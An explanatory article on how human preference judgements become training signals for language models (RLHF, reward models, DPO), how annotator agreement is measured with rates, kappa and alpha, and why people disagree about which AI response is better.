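# Human disagreement about AI outputs and its effect on preference-based training

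## How do human judgements become a training signal, and how is agreement measured?

Preference-based training is a family of methods that change an AI model's behaviour using judgements of which of two outputs is better. It is one of the standard last stages in making a chat assistant. A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of writing, and then usually learns from worked examples of good answers. After that, people (or other AI models in their place) compare pairs of its answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they pick. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers rely on comparisons because qualities such as helpfulness or tact are hard to write down as a rule, but most people can choose between two answers.

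*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, with about 40 contractors. Evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but had not had this training. Yet pairs of contractors who supplied the training data picked the same answer only about 73% of the time. Their disagreements could come from inattention or from wanting different things from a model, and the standard method treats both alike.

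### From one choice to a trained model

The modern form of the method began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. Each choice typically took three to five seconds, and about an hour of choices was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. With language models, the people judging are usually called annotators, and they compare written responses instead of clips.

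*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) follows one comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements of AI responses. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response reads "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the longer response. They may have known that Zuma had left office, or they may have liked the caution or just the full sentences. A reward model trained on this comparison receives the prompt, the two responses and the choice, but not the reason for it.

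Turning a judgement into a training signal can discard much of the annotator's opinion. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes the usual scales: a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, or an eight-point scale with no middle, so the annotator has to favour one response. Developers often reduce the answer to a win or loss before training, so faint and strong preferences count the same. The choice is also only relative, and both responses may be wrong. Christiano and colleagues counted ties as half a vote for each clip and dropped the pairs that people could not compare. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine responses at once, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt, all reflecting one person's taste.

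A reward model turns many such choices into scores. It is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things from paired contests:

P(an annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

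Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

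Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a comparison with winner w and loser l, the loss to minimise is

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l))

averaged over the dataset. If the model puts the winner 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13; if it puts the winner 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. Suppose now that 100 annotators judge the same pair and 84 of them choose A. No gap can fit all 100 choices, and the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the observed share. That happens at a gap of log(84/16), or about 1.66.

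The last step trains the language model to produce responses that score well. The base model is the model as it stood before preference-based training, and the objective includes a penalty for moving away from it:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ base model)

The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed each response's probability. It is zero if nothing has changed. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from responses near the base model's usual ones. Its scores are unreliable for responses far from these, so a language model trained to score well can drift into text that scores highly but reads badly. Here β is the optimisation strength, which is the inverse of the penalty's weight. Many papers, including that of Ouyang and colleagues, use β for the weight itself.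 Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when β is large, a small gap in score can move a great deal of probability from one response to another. A minor error in how training combined people's choices can therefore cause a major error in the model's behaviour.

At the optimum of this objective, the gap in score between two responses depends only on how much each response's probability has changed from the base model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) present in *Direct Preference Optimization*, puts the expression for this gap into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model.

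Both routes usually assume that each response has one underlying quality, which every annotator perceives in the same way but reports with some random error. Errors are assumed to be more common when two responses are close in quality. Halpern and colleagues point out that this makes annotators interchangeable and treats a conflict between them as noise around a common truth. Liu and colleagues find the same assumption in the formula, which has no term for the annotator. Christiano and colleagues also assume a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so the predicted probability of either choice never rises above 95%, however far apart two clips are in quality.

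The formula also works without the assumption that disagreement is error. Halpern and colleagues define P(A over B) as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers A. This is a share of the population, and it can reflect stable differences as easily as mistakes. The fitting procedure is the same either way, but the sensible response to a conflict differs. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement that is noise, caused by inattention, unclear guidelines or plain error, from disagreement that is signal, where annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Better instructions can reduce the noise, but when two careful people disagree because they value different things, there is no mistake to correct.

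### Agreement rate, kappa and alpha

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which two annotators choose the same response. It depends on which comparisons are counted and how many people judge each one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) leaves out every comparison in which either person expressed indifference. This removes many of the closest calls and so probably raises the rate. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor judge most comparisons, for reasons of cost, so agreement on those cannot be measured. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) collected answers from five different people for 5% of its queries. A published agreement rate can therefore come from a small sample judged by more than one person, with the rest of the training data assumed to be similar.

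The rate also includes luck. Two people who toss coins over a pair of responses agree half the time, so 73% is less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. As *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out, chance agreement comes from each annotator's own habits: multiply the rates at which the two of them use an option, then add up the products over all options. When both annotators pick each option half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. An agreement rate of 73% then gives

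κ = (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

so the annotators have covered a little under half the distance between coin-tossing and full agreement.

Equal frequencies are a reasonable assumption for comparisons, because developers can shuffle which response appears first. When the frequencies are unequal, the same agreement rate can give a much lower kappa. If each annotator picks option A 80% of the time and option B 20% of the time, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the same 73% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16. Unequal frequencies are common when people label single responses as acceptable or unacceptable and nearly all are acceptable. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports an example in which the four judges were AI models. They agreed on 84.3% of their labels for whether a response was faithful to its sources, yet kappa was lower than for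 the other qualities they graded, because 86% of responses were labelled "fully supported". Kappas from different tasks are therefore hard to compare without knowing how often each option was chosen.

Krippendorff's alpha approaches the same problem from the side of disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Cohen's kappa takes exactly two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha takes any number and allows for missing labels, which suits preference datasets, where dozens of people each judge part of the data. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example in which Meg and Owen label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Of their twenty labels, fourteen are 0 and six are 1, so two labels drawn at random from the pool would differ about 44% of the time. Meg and Owen differed 40% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.44,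 or 0.095 using unrounded figures, which means their 60% agreement is barely better than chance. Kappa for the same data is 0.09. The two differ slightly because alpha estimates chance agreement from everybody's labels pooled together, while kappa uses each annotator's label frequencies separately. On a large set of two-way choices with both options equally common, the two statistics are the same, and 73% agreement gives 0.46 on either.

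### Two readings of 73%

If one response really is better and people sometimes miss it, the agreement rate can be turned into an error rate. Let each annotator pick the right response with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)²:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.73 gives 2p² − 2p + 0.27 = 0, so p = (1 + √0.46) / 2, or about 0.84, where 0.46 is kappa. On this reading, each annotator errs on roughly one comparison in six.

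The figure of 0.84 depends on three assumptions. The first is that annotators are usually right. The equation has another root, 0.16, because two people who are usually wrong agree just as often as two who are usually right. The second is that annotators judge independently. If both favour the longer response whatever its merits, they agree more without being more accurate. The third is that all comparisons are equally hard. Suppose instead that 46% of comparisons are so obvious that nobody errs, and the other 54% are so close that everyone guesses. Agreement is still 0.46 + 0.27 = 0.73, but annotators pick the better response only 73% of the time. Difficulty does vary in practice. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. As long as annotators do no worse than guessing on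 any comparison, their average accuracy is between 73% and 84%.

People can also disagree when there is no right response and nobody makes a mistake. Suppose that 84% of a large population prefer A, 16% prefer B, and each person would give the same answer every time. Two people drawn at random both prefer A with probability 0.84² = 0.7056 and both prefer B with probability 0.16² = 0.0256, so they agree about 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to their choices learns a reward gap of 1.66 between A and B, the same as if everyone valued A more but chose B by mistake 16% of the time.

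Mixtures of error and difference produce the same figure too, and so do hidden ties:

| Population | Share choosing A | Two people agree | One person agrees with themselves when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| All value A more; 16% of choices are errors | 84% | 73% | 73% |
| 84% always choose A; 16% always choose B | 84% | 73% | 100% |
| 90% value A more, 10% value B more; 7.5% of choices are errors | 84% | 73% | 86% |
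| 68% always choose A; 32% see no difference and pick at random | 84% | 73% | 84% |

In the population where people make mistakes, more careful annotators would raise agreement, and the most common of several answers would usually be the right one. In the population where everyone is equally consistent, there are no mistakes to correct, and taking the most common answer overrules the 16% of people who accurately reported a different preference.

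Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous choices between two responses determine only the average lean towards one of them. Two groups of annotators can produce the same distribution of choices while differing widely in how much of their disagreement is lasting and how many of them had no preference to report. Any test that tries to tell two such groups apart using only these choices, however many are collected, is wrong at least half the time for one of the groups. An agreement rate alone therefore cannot separate error from real difference. Doing so requires further information, such as a second answer from the same person to the same comparison.

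## How often do people agree on which response is better?

In most studies, two people choosing between the same two responses pick the same one 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Most published rates have stayed in that range since 2020, even as the material has changed from short summaries of Reddit posts to professional work that takes most of a day to produce. But studies differ in whose choices they compare, how many options they offer and how they treat ties, and any of these can change the rate by ten percentage points or more.

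### Early rates

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper, reported much lower raw agreement. Annotators from Scale AI read four texts and picked the best. They picked the same text as the researchers 38% of the time when the goal was a happy-sounding continuation of a story, and 46% of the time when it was a summary of a Reddit post. Guessing would give 25%, so both rates are above chance, but not far above it. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of such choices. Correcting for chance gives (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47, almost exactly what 73% agreement gives with two options. So the researchers agreed among themselves about as well as people in later studies did, but they had failed to pass their standard on to the annotators.

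The researchers had not wanted a model that only copies, but the trained model learned to copy whole sentences from its source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying, and some annotators may have looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. Annotators preferred the model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons.

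For the follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI supervised its annotators much more closely. New annotators worked through a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the annotators who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the lowest performers. On comparisons between two summaries, excluding ties, annotators then agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). The 77% is partly a result of selection, since annotators who often disagreed with the researchers were less likely to stay.

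InstructGPT's contractors judged a much broader range of tasks. Those who supplied the training data had passed a screening test, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group, which took no screening test and supplied no training data, and its members agreed 77.3% of the time. Passing the test would not necessarily make people agree more, because it selected for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful outputs.

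The AI company Anthropic reported the lowest of the early two-option figures in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, which the team called poor. Crowdworkers talked with a model about anything they liked and chose between two responses at each turn. The team mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant, and picked its regular workers for the quality of their writing and conversations, without checking whether their choices matched anyone else's. This looser supervision probably explains some of the gap from OpenAI's figures. The conversations were also more open-ended than summaries, and agreement between researchers and crowdworkers is not the same measure as agreement among contractors.

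### One set of judgements, four rates

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, took 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset and had two computer science students judge each pair (33 students took part). The students could pick either response or say that they had no preference, which they did 20% of the time. What the agreement rate is depends on how one counts those answers:

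| Treatment of "no preference" | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| A third option, which both people must pick to agree | 59% |
| Half agreement if only one person has no preference | 70% |
| Drop the pair if either person has no preference | 72% |
| Agreement with any answer | 81% |

Dsouza and Kovatchev report the first and last of these rates, and the other two follow from their figures. Exactly one student had no preference on 22% of pairs, which is the difference between 81% and 59%. Since "no preference" made up 20% of all answers, both students must have given it on about 9% of pairs. That leaves 50% on which they picked the same response and 19% on which they picked opposite ones, whichever rule is used. Among only the pairs where both students had a preference, they agreed on 50 / (50 + 19), or 72%.

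*Learning to summarize from human feedback* used the rule that drops ties, so its 73% is comparable to the 72% here. Dropping ties makes a similar difference in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), where crowdworkers compared 175 pairs of dialogues and 22% of their ratings were ties. Agreement was 47.4% with ties counted as a third option and 65.1% without them. Some of that rise comes from a higher rate of agreement by chance, but kappa, which corrects for chance, also rose from 0.19 to 0.30.

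### An hour per comparison

Professionals who spent more than an hour on the average comparison agreed about as often as the students who judged chatbot responses. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of work products from 44 occupations, such as legal documents, financial models and engineering designs (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). People from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled deliverables, some by AI models and some by human experts. Two graders agreed 70.8% of the time, with a tie against a win counting as half agreement. Under the same rule, the second in the table above, the students agreed 70% of the time.

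Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to win. A high agreement rate can be misleading, because graders agree by chance more often when most verdicts go the same way. If a weak model loses to the human expert on 90% of tasks, two graders with no shared view about which tasks are the exceptions still agree on 82%, compared with 50% if the model wins half the time. The best model in the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied on 47.6% of tasks, which is close to the point where chance agreement is lowest. Agreement could rise again once a model clearly outperforms the professionals, even if the graders are no better at judging.

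OpenAI also trained a model to grade the same work. It agreed with the human graders 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less than the graders agreed with each other. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a small Gemini model agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 GDPval comparisons (72%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could be from about 55% to 84%.

### What moves the rate

People tend to agree less often when the two responses are similar. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with a human-written one, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model. Reward models often learn from pairs of the second kind. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* points out that training relies heavily on pairs of similar outputs because they are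 sampled from a single model. Persuasiveness seems especially hard to judge. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time, with an alpha of 0.12.

AI models also judge pairs less consistently when the two responses are close. For *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had two language models judge each pair ten times apiece and recorded the share of judgments that gave the more common verdict. Human annotators agreed 66% of the time on pairs where that share was below 70%, and 79% of the time on pairs where it was above 90%. So the models were inconsistent on many of the pairs that people disagreed about.

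Difficulty may not lie in the pair alone, however. Dsouza and Kovatchev also had their students rate each response separately, and the pairs that divided them under one format were mostly not the ones that divided them under the other (the correlation was 0.2). They conclude that very few examples are ambiguous whatever the format. I would not lean on that correlation too hard

With only two people per pair, a single disagreement is partly luck, so the correlation would be low even if some pairs were harder than others.

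Agreement may depend on the criterion annotators are given. In *RMB*, three students compared each pair of responses and could not call a tie. They agreed 70% of the time on which response was more helpful and 86% of the time on which was less harmful. Judging harmlessness took more than spotting a refusal, because when both responses were harmless, the students were supposed to prefer the one with more guidance. But the two rates come from different prompts, which may also explain some of the difference.

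Agreement also depends on the kind of task. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected four judgements on each of 1,752 pairs and compared each annotator with the most common answer among the other three. Agreement ranged from 59.5% for open questions to 74.3% for reasoning over numerical data. People have less to weigh when an answer is easy to verify. Lyu and colleagues suggest that open-ended responses differ in content, tone and detail at once, and that people weigh these differently.

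Experts can disagree even about what an answer states. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), medical experts labelled whether an answer stated a given claim, contradicted it or did not address it. Although this is a reading task with no choice between responses, kappa between two experts averaged 0.48. Alpha was 0.75 for claims about sepsis and 0.20 for claims about immunology, but the immunology figure is based on only 16 claims.

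Experts can also share a standard that a score fails to capture. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) checked ten experts' pairwise comparisons against a numerical score. If two experts each depart from the score 30% of the time, independently, they should disagree with each other on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of comparisons. Of the 45 pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less than this kind of calculation predicts. Hard comparisons could produce the same pattern, since everyone errs more on them, so the study simulated experts who might choose at random on a hard comparison but were never more likely than not to choose against the score. In the real data, the experts leaned against the score on six comparisons. The simulation produced an average of 0.48 such comparisons per run, and never more than four in any of its 400 runs. The experts' departures from the score were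 therefore not all mistakes.

In one dataset, annotators were more likely to agree with a unanimous choice when the others felt strongly about it. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this on HelpSteer3, a public dataset from Nvidia in which annotators rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. They took cases where at least two annotators all favoured the same response and checked whether one further annotator, whose judgement they had set aside, favoured it too. That annotator agreed in 96.35% of 3,236 cases when the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, and in all 3,929 cases when it was higher.

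Khorasani and colleagues warn that these rates apply only where the other annotators already agree. That condition alone cannot explain such high rates. If two people agree 72% of the time and everyone judges independently, then when two people agree, a third will agree with them about 81% of the time, whatever the mix of easy and hard comparisons. A likely explanation is that the dataset's makers had removed records with widely differing judgements before release. Such a filter would also exaggerate the effect of strength, because dissenting from two strong preferences puts someone further from them on the scale than dissenting from two weak ones. It is still plausible that people agree more when preferences are stronger. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers could find a confidence level for each annotator above which they expected the annotator to agree with the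 researchers' choices 80% of the time, compared with about 73% overall.

### Three labels instead of one

A developer who pays for several judgements of each comparison can train on the most common choice, called the majority label. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a single annotator agreed with a researcher 72% of the time, and the majority label from three annotators agreed 77% of the time. Annotators also agreed with each other 72% of the time, which is enough to work out how much the majority label should have improved agreement with the researcher.

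Suppose that every choice, including the researcher's, is an independent draw that lands on the more popular response with probability p. The equation that turned 73% agreement into 0.84 turns 72% into p ≈ 0.83. At least two of three annotators then pick the popular response with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.92

and the researcher matches the majority label with probability

0.83 × 0.92 + 0.17 × 0.08 ≈ 0.78

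The prediction of 78% is close to the observed 77%. The five-point gain shows that majority labels better predict what one more person will choose, but not that they are more correct, because p could again reflect either accuracy or a split in taste. Even a majority of a thousand annotators would match the researcher only 83% of the time, because the researcher disagrees with the popular choice the other 17% of the time.

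The rise to 77% means that on many comparisons people lean towards one summary without being unanimous. If some comparisons were obvious and people chose at random on the rest, as in the earlier picture, the majority label would match the researcher no more often than a single annotator does.

### Which rates can be compared?

Correcting for chance agreement can remove some of the differences between studies. The last column below shows each group's agreement above chance as a share of the distance from chance to full agreement. Unless a study reports its own chance level or statistic, the calculation assumes that people pick each option equally often.

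| Source | Whose choices | Options and ties | Agreement | Above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers and annotators, summaries | Four options | 46% | 0.28 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers | Two, ties dropped | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened contractors | Rankings of 4 to 9 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
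| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers and crowdworkers | Two | 63% | 0.26 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Students, helpfulness | Two, no ties allowed | 70% | 0.40 |
| Lyu and colleagues | One annotator and the majority of three | Two, ties allowed | 67% | 0.36 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals | Two, ties count half | 70.8% | 0.42 at most |
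| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | Crowdworkers | Two, ties dropped | 65.1% | 0.30 |

The 67% figure from Lyu and colleagues needs a further correction, because a majority of three is easier to match than one person. Reversing the three-label calculation gives about 62% agreement between two individuals, assuming all comparisons are equally hard and the few ties make no difference.

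Other measures can't be converted to pairwise agreement. In *DIYHealth Suite* (2026), five raters ranked six answers to each health question, and two raters counted as agreeing on an answer if their ranks for it differed by at most one. Most kappas fell between 0.61 and 0.80, well above nearly everything in the table. But if one rater ranks answer A first and B second, and another ranks them the other way around, they agree on both answers under this rule, though they would disagree in a pairwise study.

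Agreement rates are safer to compare within a study than between studies, as long as the same people judge the same kind of pairs under the same rule. No formula corrects for differences in how studies chose their pairs. When researchers compared Reddit summaries, their agreement rate ranged from 65% to 80% depending only on which summaries they compared, and most of the two-option rates in the table fall within that range.

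## Why do people prefer different responses?

People often prefer different responses because they want different things from the same request, such as a quick answer or the full background, or because they read an unclear prompt differently. Gender, politics and ethnicity also affect people's judgements somewhat, but members of the same group still disagree a great deal. In many cases, several responses are good enough, so people choose between them by slight preference or chance.

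### Ten causes of disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) studied two public datasets in which several people judged the same pair of responses, mostly to requests from real users. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could call one response slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses for helpfulness from 1 to 5, on about 12,000 pairs. The paper treated a one-point gap between these scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

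The team called preferences diverging when annotators favoured opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This happened on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators on both sides had significant preferences on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The team had access to the HelpSteer2 pairs with the most disagreement, which the public version leaves out. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. With this weighting, two strong preferences in opposite directions count far more than a tie against a slight preference.

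Carelessness alone could produce a divergence rate of 39%. If annotators made errors 16% of the time, which would explain 73% agreement, four annotators would be unanimous on only about half of all response pairs (0.84⁴ + 0.16⁴ ≈ 0.50). Finding out why people disagreed therefore required reading the responses.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined 100 pairs of responses with diverging preferences from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages in each column below add up to about 160%.

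| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
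| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Earlier research had found that annotators favour longer responses on average, but many people may still prefer the shorter one. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's strengths, and the other showed its command prompt, ready for input. Both are fair readings of the request. Disagreements about safety can involve values more directly. When asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response listed some and the other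 ruled the practice out.

These percentages are rough. With 50 pairs, an observed share of 38% is compatible with a true share of about 26% to 52%, so the gap between 38% and 44% could easily be chance. The coders also disagreed at times. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when the coders' sets of causes had to match exactly, and alpha was 0.68 and 0.62 with partial credit for overlapping sets. The difference in refusals is too large to be chance, but it probably comes from the prompts. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which contain many requests that a model might refuse.

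The coders also had to infer each cause from the responses, because they had no explanations from the annotators. If one response is much longer, length may have decided the choice, or it may only be the most visible difference. The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the responses, which some annotators miss or mind less than others. The responses can't show whether an annotator misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste and not from annotators' mistakes. Their coding shows that most diverging pairs gave reasonable people something to disagree about, but it cannot show how often carelessness decided the choice.

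### Differences between groups

HelpSteer2's annotators disagreed even though they all lived in the United States. People in the same country may still differ by gender, age, politics or ethnicity. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate single responses for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness on five-point scales. Each participant rated five responses, and about three people rated each response. All the prompts concerned gender. The team chose one small model without safety filtering to generate the responses, so that participants would see some offensive material.

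The team then estimated the effect of each trait while holding the others fixed. Their method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the reported percentages are most likely changes in odds. The corresponding changes in probability are smaller. The last column below shows them for a case where the comparison group has a 50% chance of giving a rating above some point on the scale.

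| Group | Comparison group | Quality | Reported difference | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 18% lower | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 20.9% lower | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 27.9% higher | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher | 56% |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | 58% higher | 61% |
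| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | 44% higher | 59% |
| Aged 51 to 60 | Aged 18 to 30 | Helpfulness | 40.6% lower | 37% |

The differences between groups depend on the quality being rated. Men and women differed in their ratings of toxicity but not detectably in their ratings of helpfulness, and raters' politics made no detectable difference to toxicity ratings. Models that the team trained on different groups' ratings also behaved differently, so even modest gaps can matter.

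Most of the disagreement, however, was between people in the same group. For toxicity, alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants and 0.44 among Black participants. People in these groups therefore disagreed 56% to 67% as much as they would have by chance. Women did not agree closely with each other, as they would have if gender explained most of the conflict over toxicity. These figures split people by only one trait at a time, so a narrower group, such as young conservative women, might agree more. Some of the remaining disagreement could also come from individuals rating inconsistently.

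The study suggests that similar people may also disagree because they weigh the same qualities differently. Of the responses participants rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8% as toxic and 33.5% as stereotypically biased. Two people could notice the same qualities in a pair of responses and still choose differently if one cares more about warmth and the other about stereotypes.

### Differences between countries

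PRISM, the dataset with the question about South Africa's president, has the widest reach of the public datasets of human judgements. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 models on topics of their choice. Participants rated each of up to four models' responses to their opening prompt on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects, so they expected more disagreement than in everyday use.

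Before the conversations, participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. Ratings for the importance of value alignment averaged 54 and were spread widely on both sides of that average.

In a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants' favourite models varied with where they lived. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, Llama-7B fell seven places in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. Some of this variation is probably chance, because the top ten models were so close that random samples of 100 participants often ranked them differently. People in different regions also asked about different things, and a model can lose places because it handles a popular topic badly. To limit this problem, the study looked at groups of nearly identical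 prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed within such groups.

In PRISM, participants gave higher scores to longer responses, numbered lists and responses that ended with a question, and lower scores to refusals. But these and similar features together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. This is consistent with the finding that people often disagree about length and format, because the regression measures average effects. If half of the participants like lists and the other half dislike them, the average effect is zero. The models also had instructions to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, so PRISM contains nothing like the choice between 356 words and 53.

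No model came close to being everyone's favorite. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of receiving the highest rating in an opening turn. If all models were equally popular and participants always saw four, each would have a 25% chance.

PRISM's participants came from 75 countries, but Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that more than 40% were from the United States or the United Kingdom and over 65% were white. All of them spoke English. Participants wrote their own prompts, so usually only one person judged each set of responses, which makes it impossible to calculate an ordinary agreement rate.

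*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a survey by Meta researchers, offers a cleaner comparison between countries because everyone chose from the same responses. It covered nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom", in their local language or, for half of the Indian sample, in English. For most prompts, the responses varied along one of two dimensions that separate countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running study of people's beliefs. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression. Participants chose between a response at each end of the dimension, a balanced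 response and a model's default response.

Preferences were distributed similarly in all five countries and varied widely within each one. The similarity between countries is the better supported finding. The team scored each person by averaging their choices, excluding the times they chose the default, which Americans did 61% of the time. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, so the average American's scores rest on five or six choices, or about three per dimension. Averages of three choices would vary widely even if everyone had identical values and picked at random. This noise largely cancels out in the average of thousands of people, so it should not hide a large difference between countries.

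However, leaving out the default responses might hide a difference between countries. Italians chose the default 53% of the time, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The default responses mostly leaned towards secular values or self-expression, so excluding them may have removed part of a real difference in values. The countries may also have differed in how much they liked the default's style.

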